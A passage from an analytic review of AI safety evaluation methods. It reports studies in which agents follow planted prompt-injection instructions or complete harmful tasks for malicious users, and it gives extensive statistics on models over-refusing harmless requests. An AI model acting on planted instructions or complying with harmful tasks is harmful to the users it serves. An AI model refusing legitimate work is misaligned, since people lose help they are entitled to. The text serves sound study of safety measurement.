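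The tests were small, with only about eight openly malicious tasks, on which the rate rose from 50% to 100%. In the accidental cases, the agent had no harmful request to decline, and success meant doing what the user asked without noticing the danger. Still, extra reasoning could have led the model to notice more dangers and refuse, but in these tests it only made the harm more frequent.

### Failing to understand is different from failing to act

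An agent may also avoid harm because it never noticed or understood the harmful instruction. It has not declined, but it has not tried and failed either. If a tester counts attempts, these cases lower the agent's measured willingness, even though the agent made no decision about harm. Separating them requires another term:

P(harmful result) = P(understands) × P(attempts | understands) × P(succeeds | attempts)

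Suppose an agent notices half of the planted instructions, follows 80% of the ones it notices, and never attempts one it hasn't noticed. Its measured willingness, the share of all planted instructions it follows, is 0.4. If an upgrade lets it notice 95% of them, its measured willingness rises to 0.76, although it still follows 80% of the ones it notices.

Agents seem to overlook harmful instructions often. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) examined attacks hidden in skill files, documents that tell a coding agent how to do a job. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent overlooked the malicious setup step or didn't commit to it. Explicit refusals appeared in only 17 of the 111 failures with a Gemini agent and 95 of the 732 with a Qwen agent. Some agents skipped the step because it seemed irrelevant to the task. A search for refusal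 phrases could count that as a safety refusal, even though the agent had made no judgment about safety.

*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied planted instructions that look almost harmless, such as one to star an attacker's software project. It counted an attack as successful if the agent showed an intention to carry it out, even if it never finished, so an inability to complete the task should not have affected the score. Yet some of the strongest models were the most vulnerable to attacks that involved visiting pages or interacting with posts. These attacks succeeded 75.0% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 39.6% against Qwen3.7-Plus, compared with roughly 10% to 15% against GLM-5V-Turbo and GPT-5.1.

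The researchers argue that an agent has to understand the attacker's false explanation before it can be fooled by it, and that the low scores of weaker models "reflect incompetence rather than genuine defense". GLM-5V-Turbo and GPT-5.1 have similar scores, but the researchers attribute GLM-5V-Turbo's to lack of understanding and GPT-5.1's to caution from safety training, mainly because GPT-5.1 is generally more capable. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A comprehension check, such as asking each agent afterwards what the page had told it to do, would have been more convincing.

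Labels can also blur the distinction between inability and refusal. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports a 12.5% share for an outcome called "Incapable". But this category includes unnecessary refusals as well as abandoned tasks, so the share can't be read as a measure of low ability.

Better understanding can also make an agent safer. An agent that recognizes a planted instruction as an attack can ignore it, and one that sees the danger in a wet cloth can stop. Better understanding can therefore raise or lower the number of harmful results, depending on how the agent uses it.

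### Is inability a form of safety?

There is a reasonable case for counting a failed attempt as a pass. If an agent tries to steal a file and fails, the file is still private. A company that runs a fixed agent with a fixed set of tools may care only about how many attacks succeed, so the attack success rate is the right metric for that purpose.

Even then, an attacker can keep trying. An agent that completes a ten-step task in 11% of attempts has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Repeated attempts can also overcome refusals, but an attacker using a willing agent doesn't face that obstacle.

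Incompetence also makes an agent less useful to its user. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) compared three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, on attacks against web software. The agents carried 38 to 40 of 44 attacks through to their consequences and completed 76% to 83% of their legitimate tasks. Execution errors caused the small differences in attack success, and similar errors spoiled legitimate work. An operator would want to fix those errors, which would also remove the protection they give against attacks.

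Liao and colleagues tested what can happen after upgrades by giving several generations of Claude agents the same 50 tasks. Each agent started from the beginning of the task and had to find its own way to the page with the planted instruction. The researchers then inspected the outcomes by hand.

| Agent | Never reached the instruction | Ignored it | Tried and failed | Detected the attack | Attack succeeded |
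|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 |

Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 both had a 50% attack success rate. But Sonnet 3.7 avoided 22 of the attacks because it got lost or couldn't finish, while Opus 4.6 avoided 25 because it recognized them. When the researchers placed Sonnet 3.7 on the page with the planted instruction, attacks succeeded on all 50 tasks. They chose these tasks because agents were especially vulnerable to them in that setup, so the 100% rate is not typical. Still, it suggests that resistance had almost nothing to do with Sonnet 3.7's 50% rate.

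By Opus 4.5 the failures had nearly disappeared, and the attack success rate rose to 83%. It then fell to 50% with Opus 4.6, an even more capable agent. So upgrading an agent doesn't necessarily make it more dangerous, but it removes the protection that came from inability, and the developer has to replace that protection. Opus 4.6's detections are more likely to keep working as tools improve, although a better-disguised attack might get past them.

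A change of tools can have the same effect as a change of model. In WASP, agents whose software logged them in and let them go straight to a web address did better at ordinary tasks than agents that had to do everything by mouse and keyboard. The mouse-and-keyboard agents spent many of their actions getting to the right page and often lost track of where they were supposed to start. Giving such an agent a better browser interface would probably help it with the attacker's task as much as with the user's.

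Inability offers little protection against some kinds of misuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps on behalf of a malicious user, with the researchers intercepting the final action. Four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the tasks on a real device and almost never refused. In a larger test with nine agents and 144 tasks, fraud was one of the most harmful categories but also among the easiest, because many scams consist of ordinary actions such as sending messages and posting contact details. The agents did worst on unfair competition, one of the less alarming categories, where one agent, Seed-2.0-Pro, completed only 8.3% of the tasks.

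## When does an over-cautious model pass because it refuses too much?

A program that refuses every request gets a perfect score on any harmful-compliance benchmark, so a tester also has to include harmless requests and give credit for answering them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which compares up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, includes both kinds of test. A model generally earns the point on HarmBench by refusing, but on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests, it earns the point by answering, so a program that refuses everything would score 0% there.

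Always holding back or always proceeding earns little credit on tests that mix cases where the model should proceed with cases where it shouldn't. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents proceed with a workplace action or hold it back. Always holding back gets 47.2% of the decisions right, and always proceeding gets 52.8%. The models tested erred heavily toward caution. They wrongly held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and wrongly proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back.

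Real models have come close to refusing everything. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) found in *OR-Bench* that Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, answered none of the benchmark's roughly 600 harmful prompts but also refused 99.8% of its hardest harmless ones.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Models answer nearly all everyday questions, so testers look for over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

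Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand for *XSTest*, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings, as in asking how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Others ask about violence in a video game or for a fictional character's private details. They then changed a few words in the prompts to produce 200 harmful contrasts, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a process. Without the contrasts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

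Three of the researchers labeled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal mixes the two, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to do it. Any direct attempt at an answer counted as compliance, even if it was inaccurate, so a weak model's mistakes did not raise its refusal rate.

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully answered |
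|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts, about seven times GPT-4's 8.4%. But GPT-4 and both versions of Llama 2 are almost equally safe if judged by the last column alone.

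Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, which means that a model reacts to words like "kill" instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. This explanation fits many of the examples, but it fits less well with Llama 2's worst category, violence in a harmless setting. With its original system prompt, the model fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in that category. In most of these refusals it recognized the setting, so it had evidently picked up more than the alarming word. The researchers could not check their explanation against the training data because Meta had not published it.

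XSTest is now too easy to separate leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a group of recent models, including Claude Opus 5, refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts. These figures support Röttger and colleagues' warning that a good result on XSTest does not show that a model is free of over-refusal.

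### How OR-Bench produces harder prompts

Cui and colleagues automated the writing with Mixtral 8×7B, a model with few safety restrictions. It wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that were meant to be harmless but still provoke a refusal. For example, it could turn a question about breaking into a house into a plea from someone who has lost their keys.

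Many rewrites were still harmful, so the researchers kept only those that a majority of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged harmless. The three models sometimes rejected harmless prompts because of single words such as "illegal". The researchers therefore had a Mistral model without safety training answer the rejected prompts, and restored any prompt whose answer the three models judged safe.

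The full set has 80,000 prompts. The researchers drew a hard subset of about 1,000 from those that at least three leading models had refused. The table gives some results for models from 2023 and 2024, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Full set refused | Hard subset refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% | 1.9% |
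| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o | – | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.2% | 37.7% | 21.3% |

### Why hard test sets overstate everyday over-refusal

Claude 3 Opus refused 9.0% of the full set but 91.0% of the hard subset. The rate jumped because Cui and colleagues used models' refusals to select the hard prompts, and Claude 3 Opus is one of the six models they name. The six models' average refusal rate on the subset was 62%. If they were the whole panel, and at least three of them had to refuse each prompt, that average could hardly have been below 50%, whatever their refusal rates on other prompts.

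Models outside the panel had no such floor, which biases the comparison in favor of GPT-4o. That bias can't explain the whole difference, though, because Claude 3 Haiku was also outside the six-model panel and refused 96.2%.

Cui and colleagues say that the hard subset amplifies the results and that the full set is a better guide to normal use. But every prompt in the full set started out as a harmful request, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user meets a refusal. The full set may also be a rather mild test. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examined how models represent the prompts internally and found that many of the 80,000 sit close to plainly benign ones, which models rarely refuse.

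Selecting prompts because models refuse them also concentrates labeling errors. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass moderation are harmful, or 180 in every 10,000. If three or more leading models refused 80% of those but only 3% of the 9,820 harmless ones, the hard subset would contain 144 harmful prompts and about 295 harmless ones, and about a third of its labels would be wrong. These refusal rates are made up, and the true share of wrong labels is unknown. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may contain toxic or debatable prompts, so a model may be right to refuse some of them.

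Recent figures for one model show how much the choice of prompts matters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports that 23.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard got no answer from Claude Opus 5. A separate classifier run by the provider blocked 17.4%, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. On Anthropic's own benign prompts, the rate was 0.09%. Both results can be correct because only OR-Bench-Hard consists of prompts that earlier models had refused.

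Over-refusal also varies by topic. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Its over-refusal scores also had a weak negative correlation with XSTest scores (−0.163), so a model that rarely refuses harmless prompts on one test may refuse them more often on the other.

### What happens when a developer makes a model stricter

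Cui and colleagues gave several models a system prompt telling them to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo had been refusing 62% of the harmful prompts, and the instruction raised that by about 35 percentage points, which would put its safety score at roughly 97%. It also raised the model's refusals of hard harmless prompts by about 55 points. Mistral Large had a much better trade-off, refusing about 20 points more of the harmful prompts and only 10 points more of the hard harmless ones. For both models, the increase in refusals of ordinary users' harmless prompts was probably far smaller than these figures, which come from the hard subset.

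Several published jailbreak defenses have been tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, and most raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The in-context defense, which places demonstrations of safe behavior before the user's request, produced the most refusals of both kinds. SmoothLLM, which makes slightly altered copies of the request and combines the responses, had a small effect on both. Papers proposing such defenses mostly report only the share of attacks stopped, which leaves out any increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

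Making a model less cautious can also make it answer more harmful prompts. Between the March 2023 and January 2024 releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, while the share of harmful prompts answered rose from 5.3% to 37.9%. The same could happen to Model C in the earlier example.

Much of the caution in two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, seems to have added very little safety, at least on these tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less than half as much of the hard subset as Claude 3 Opus, and answered only slightly more of the harmful prompts (3.0% against 1.9%). Removing Llama 2's system prompt roughly halved its full and partial refusals on XSTest, from 59.6% to 29.6%, and the model still fully answered none of the harmful prompts.

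There is still an argument for some over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues point out that refusing a harmless request does not obviously cause harm in itself. A developer might sensibly have a model refuse to help stage a massacre for a TV show if answering would let any attacker get through by claiming to write for television. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the extra refusals improve jailbreak resistance, which neither XSTest nor OR-Bench's main results measure.

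### When the refusal rate ranks models wrongly

XSTest and OR-Bench make it hard to tell whether a model responds to a request's danger or its wording, since their harmless and harmful prompts often differ in both. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same and changes only the biological risk. Its 141 prompts form 47 matched triples, all about computational protein design. In one triple, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the version the researchers call dual-use, meaning the work has both legitimate and harmful applications.

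In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models, with the same neutral system prompt. Three language models acting as judges sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response.

A low refusal rate on these prompts could mean that a model is discerning or that it never refuses anything. To distinguish the two, the study included 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. These openly ask for steps to make something more harmful and give no medical or defensive purpose. Eight models refused them at least 95% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 tries.

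Weidener and colleagues then measured sensitivity, which is how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, apart from how strict it is. They used Youden's J:

J = P(refusal | dual-use request) − P(refusal | benign request)

A perfect score is 1. A model that refuses everything gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that refuses nothing also gets 0 − 0 = 0.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | Control refused | J |
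|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
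| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 is the safest of the 19 models by overall refusal rate, but its J is barely better than that of the program that always refuses. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate and first by J.

The overall refusal rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, which would normally look like a safety improvement. Counting a prompt as refused when the model refused it in most of five tries, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. It answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused 100% of dual-use prompts, so that rate could not rise. Weidener and colleagues add that the extra benign refusals are not evidence of better resistance to determined attackers, which their benchmark does not test.

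But J also reflects a value judgment, because it gives a percentage point of wrongly refused benign requests the same weight as a point of wrongly answered dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 fully complied with 16.2% of the dual-use prompts, and Opus 4.6 with none. Someone whose main fear is an engineered pathogen could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6, even though it refuses a third of the benign requests.

J also assumes that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is debatable. These prompts keep a legitimate research setting, and a protein that binds to a toxin might be useful as a treatment. When the researchers used the 15 control prompts as the harmful class instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.132 to 0.922, second only to Grok's 0.970. Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.7 still scored poorly, at 0.085 and 0.234, because they refused many benign prompts, which lowers J whichever harmful class is used.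 The criticism of those two models is therefore solid, but the assessment of Gemini depends almost entirely on whether it should have refused the dual-use prompts.

A refusal rate also leaves out partly helpful responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro partially complied with 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, addressing the task but hedging or leaving things out. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least a tenth. The researchers have not yet checked whether those answers would help anyone do harm.

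Some of the refusals may have come from a filter rather than the models. Anthropic's service returned all of its refusals on the control prompts as blocked content, and 99.8% of its refusals on the main prompts carried the same reason code, which suggests a filter with a few standard responses. The source of a refusal makes no difference to a customer, but it matters a lot to a researcher studying the effects of safety training, because the filter's decisions would look like the model's.

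Overall refusal rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Their overall rate would have been even higher on a benchmark with a larger share of enzyme design requests.

Over-refusal can also look like inability. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares four models on eight sets of ordinary biomedical questions. Three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text benchmarks. Fable 5 refused far more, and wherever its refusals were common, it ranked last on raw accuracy. It ranked first when only the questions it answered were counted. That correction could overstate the accuracy of a model that refuses whatever it finds hard. But on one medical exam, the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258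 questions that Fable 5 missed, so most of those questions were not especially difficult.

### Who decides what is harmless?

An over-refusal rate is only as reliable as the judgment that the requests are harmless. On OR-Bench's prompts, GPT-4 agreed with Gemini 1.5 Pro 83% of the time, but Claude 3 Opus agreed with Gemini only 53% of the time. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus off the panel of moderators because it labeled so many prompts toxic. Including it would have removed many borderline prompts from the set and probably made the Claude models look less over-cautious.

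Some of OR-Bench's labels are debatable. It labels a question about making street art without legal consequences as harmless and one about gaining followers in ways that break a platform's guidelines as toxic, but many people would swap the two labels.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) argues that models wrongly refuse many requests for help with breaking rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Its examples include a journalist living under censorship and a tenant facing a housing policy that discriminates against families. XSTest and OR-Bench can't detect this kind of refusal, because they define over-refusal by whether the request is safe, and these users do want to break a rule.

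The researchers had a language model write 1,290 such cases, covering rules set by 19 kinds of authority, from governments to landlords. Another automated check removed any case where a reasonable, politically moderate person would not immediately see the injustice. A control group of cases involved fair rules, properly applied. GPT-5.4 then graded the responses of 18 model configurations, counting a response as help only if it gave advice the user could act on.

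The models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with a defective rule. They may have declined partly because the help itself was dangerous, for example because it required hacking skills. But they still declined in 59.6% of the cases where the researchers' check found no such danger. They did distinguish somewhat between good and bad rules, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to evade fair ones.

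According to the grader, the models considered whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the defective-rule cases, but often refused anyway. That figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the grader credited models with this reasoning too readily. Still, if the pattern is real, better moral reasoning would not by itself reduce refusals.

Some of this may not be over-refusal. In the test, the rule is unjust by design. In real use, a model gets only one side of a dispute with a landlord and can't check it, and bad advice could get the user evicted or arrested. The 75.4% also includes responses that expressed sympathy and suggested legal remedies, which some developers would consider the right answer. But legal remedies are little use to a journalist whose government wrote the censorship law.

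Refusing less does not solve the problem on its own, because a model may also help when the rule is fair. Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of the cases with a defective rule, more than any other model, but also in 33.5% of the cases with a fair rule. The GPT-5.4 models helped in at most 10.8% of the defective-rule cases.

The way a tester labels disputed requests can change a model's scores even if its behavior stays the same. Model A from the earlier example refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and 2 of 100 harmless ones. Suppose the tester adds 20 requests for help evading unjust rules, and the model refuses 15 and helps with 5. If the tester labels the new requests harmless, the over-refusal rate rises from 2% to 14%. If the tester labels them harmful, the over-refusal rate stays at 2% and the safety score falls from 95% to 92%.

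## Do models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones?

Models that refused more harmful requests clearly also refused more harmless ones in two large comparisons, but two others found almost no link. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on OR-Bench and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the share of harmful prompts a model refused and the share of hard harmless prompts it refused. They concluded that most models simply accept more over-refusal in exchange for safety. *SSP-Bench*, which generates new test prompts and covers 24 mostly newer models, reports a correlation of 0.836 between a similar pair of measures. Claude 3.5, for example, responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful prompts but refused 32.2% of the harmless ones. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 51.7% and 1.3%.

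But Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across their 21 models, and concluded that the two are effectively unrelated. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave unsafe responses to 11.7% of the harmful ones. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and a harmless rewrite of each. The rank correlation between violations of medical ethics and over-refusal was −0.099.

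These two studies count harmful responses instead of refusals, so a trade-off would appear as a negative correlation. We reverse their signs from here on so that a positive number always means that safer models refuse more harmless requests.

| Study | Models | What counts as safe on a harmful request | Correlation with over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 32 | Refusal | 0.89 (rank) |
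| *SSP-Bench* | 24 | Refusal or safe answer | 0.836 (rank) |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 | No violation of medical ethics | 0.099 (rank) |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 | Refusal or safe answer | 0.032 (linear) |

The 0.836 correlation seems to leave out the four models in Google's Gemma 3 family. It matches the correlation calculated from the published scores of the other 20 models, and adding the Gemma 3 models lowers it to about 0.77. Those four had low over-refusal and fairly good safety scores. However, the paper gives Gemma-3-27B a safety rate of 85.5% in one place and 13.5% in another, so it is unclear whether that model is an exception.

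### Sensitivity and strictness

Signal detection theory can account for both kinds of result. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence for one exceeds a threshold. For refusals, the observer is the model, the evidence is the model's estimate of how dangerous a request is, and reporting a signal means refusing.

Suppose the perceived danger of harmless requests follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful requests the standard deviation is also 1, but the mean is d′. The model refuses any request whose perceived danger is above a threshold c. Then:

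P(refusal | harmful request) = Φ(d′ − c)

P(refusal | harmless request) = Φ(−c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The distance d′ is the model's sensitivity, and a lower threshold c makes the model stricter in refusing requests.

| d′ | c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
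| 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |

The top three rows show equally sensitive models that differ only in their threshold. Their refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rise and fall together, so the two rates are positively correlated. In the rows where c is half of d′ (d′ = 1, 2 and 3), the more sensitive models refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, so the correlation is negative.

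Real models differ in both respects, and the correlation depends on which varies more. Let k = c − d′/2 be the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. If d′ and k vary independently across models, and z is the inverse of Φ, the correlation between the z-values of the two refusal rates is:

r = (Var(k) − Var(d′)/4) / (Var(k) + Var(d′)/4)

If the standard deviation of sensitivity (d′) is 1, the correlation is 0.88 when the standard deviation of strictness (k) is 2, 0.6 when it is 1, and zero when it is 0.5. Even when the correlation is zero, making any one of these models stricter would increase both kinds of refusal. The correlation doesn't reflect this because differences in sensitivity across the group cancel out the pattern.

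A tester can estimate how well a model separates harmful from harmless requests (d′) and its threshold for refusing (c) from its refusal rates, since d′ = z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate) and c = −z(harmless refusal rate). On OR-Bench's hard subset, d′ is 1.43 for the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.45 for the January 2024 release, while c rose from −0.19 to 1.14. The later release therefore seems to separate the two kinds of request about as well as the earlier one but refuse less readily. GPT-4 Turbo refused exactly as many hard harmless prompts as the January 2024 release, so its threshold is the same, but its d′ is 2.95 because it refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts instead of 62.1%.

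These estimates depend on which harmless prompts are used. With the full set instead of the hard subset, d′ is about 2.0 and 2.7 for the two GPT-3.5 releases, which suggests that sensitivity improved as well. The January 2024 release was also one of the models used to select the hard subset, which probably makes it look less sensitive there. The theory also assumes that perceived danger follows two normal distributions with the same spread, which may not be true.

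### Changes within a model or family

If the theory is right, the correlation should be clearer in comparisons that hold sensitivity roughly constant, such as tests of the same model under different instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave each of 13 models the same requests under 24 kinds of system prompt. The prompts combined eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, with three levels of explicitness.

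The prompts mainly changed the threshold for refusing, k, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that emphasized answering and 0.302 under prompts that emphasized refusing. All 13 models were stricter under the latter. For a model with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4, that change would raise refusals from 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% for harmless ones. More explicit prompts also made models stricter, but average d′ stayed almost the same, at 2.36 for vague prompts and 2.41 for the most explicit ones. The models differed greatly from one another in both sensitivity and strictness.

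The grading in this experiment was fairly weak. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the responses without seeing the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the three leading commercial models. Those three models also responded to 28 to 30 requests under each prompt, while the others responded to 850. Still, random grading errors are unlikely to have moved the threshold in the same direction in all 13 models.

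Nakao and Takemoto found something similar within model families. Although the correlation across all 72 models was only 0.099, it was 0.893 among the seven Claude models and 0.821 among the seven Gemini models. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but both correlations were statistically significant. Models from one developer probably share much of their training data and methods, so they may differ more in strictness than in sensitivity. Sensitivity varies much more across developers. Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.0% of the harmless instructions, the most of any model, yet it violated medical ethics on more than 60% of the harmful ones, compared with at most 43% if it had refused those at random at the same rate.

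New versions can change either quantity. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured how well agents recognize tasks that they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek, d′ barely moved, from 1.27 to 1.32, while k rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer agent was readier to act. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, k rose from 0.13 to 0.47 and d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78. The DeepSeek results alone would suggest a pure trade-off, but the newer GPT agent was both readier to act and better at recognizing which tasks to decline.

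When Nakao and Takemoto added a reminder to behave responsibly, MedGemma 4B went from refusing 7.0% of the harmless instructions to 96.3%, but it still violated medical ethics on at least 71.9% of the harmful ones. No refusal threshold can produce both results if the model rates harmful instructions as more dangerous than harmless ones, so the threshold theory doesn't explain this case. The model may have stopped handling the task sensibly, or the grader may have counted some failed or confused responses as violations.

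### Why did the 21-model audit find almost no correlation?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two correlations. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.032 runs from about −0.41 to 0.46, far below the 0.89 on OR-Bench.

The choice of statistic explains some of the gap. Al Hasan and Biswas used a linear correlation, which can depend heavily on one extreme value, and Airavata refused almost four times as many harmless prompts as any other model. Recalculating from the published OR-Bench figures gives the same correlation of 0.032. Excluding Airavata raises it to about 0.40, and a rank correlation with all 21 models is about 0.31. Neither is statistically significant, but both suggest a moderate trade-off rather than none.

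On OR-Bench's full set of harmless prompts, for which Cui and colleagues published results for 20 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmless and harmful prompts is still about 0.88, so the hard subset is not the reason for the high correlation. A shared grading error is also a less likely explanation. A grader that mistook cautious answers for refusals on both sets of prompts would create a positive correlation by itself, but the researchers graded the full set by searching for refusal phrases and the harmful prompts with GPT-4.

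#### A different sample of models

The audit covered small models from many developers and regions, including some that did well on both measures and some that did badly on both. Jais-7B and Qwen-2-7B refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, 3.07% and 2.91%, but Jais gave unsafe responses to 14.86% of the harmful prompts, 45 times Qwen's 0.33%. Such a difference in how well models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones lowers the correlation.

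If every response that was not unsafe is counted as a refusal, the audit's d′ values range roughly from 1.4 for Airavata to 5.4 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Some models gave no unsafe responses, so their values are even higher or impossible to calculate. On OR-Bench's full set, 19 of the 20 models fall between about 2.0 and 3.8. These ranges suggest that sensitivity varied much more in the audit, although they are not strictly comparable because counting safe answers as refusals raises d′.

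Five models appear in both studies, which allows a small direct test.

| Model | Harmful answered, Cui and colleagues | Unsafe responses, Al Hasan and Biswas | Hard harmless refused, Cui and colleagues | Harmless refused, Al Hasan and Biswas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4% | 0.00% | 87.4% | 10.38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 0.00% | 80.0% | 7.88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.0% | 0.30% | 69.3% | 11.12% |
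| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.46% | 31.0% | 3.67% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 15.0% | 4.30% | 39.2% | 0.85% |

For these five models, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal is 0.90 in the OR-Bench figures and about 0.67 in the audit's. So the audit's methods also show a fairly strong trade-off when applied to models from the OR-Bench sample. Five models are too few to prove much, but we would expect this result if the choice of models explained much of the difference between the two studies.

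#### Harmful compliance near zero

When a model almost never gives harmful help, making it stricter can't improve its score much. With d′ at 5, lowering c from 2.5 to 1.5 raises refusals from 0.6% to 6.7% on harmless requests, but only from 99.4% to 99.98% on harmful ones. A benchmark with a few hundred harmful prompts would hardly detect the increase on harmful requests. Ten of the audit's 21 models had unsafe rates below 1% on OR-Bench, so this ceiling effect could have hidden part of a trade-off.

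Near-perfect scores probably hid only a small part of the correlation. Among the 11 models without such scores, the rank correlation is about 0.42, only a little higher than the 0.31 for all 21. In the study by Nakao and Takemoto, violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, so no model was close to a perfect score, but the overall correlation was still near zero.

#### Refusals and safe answers

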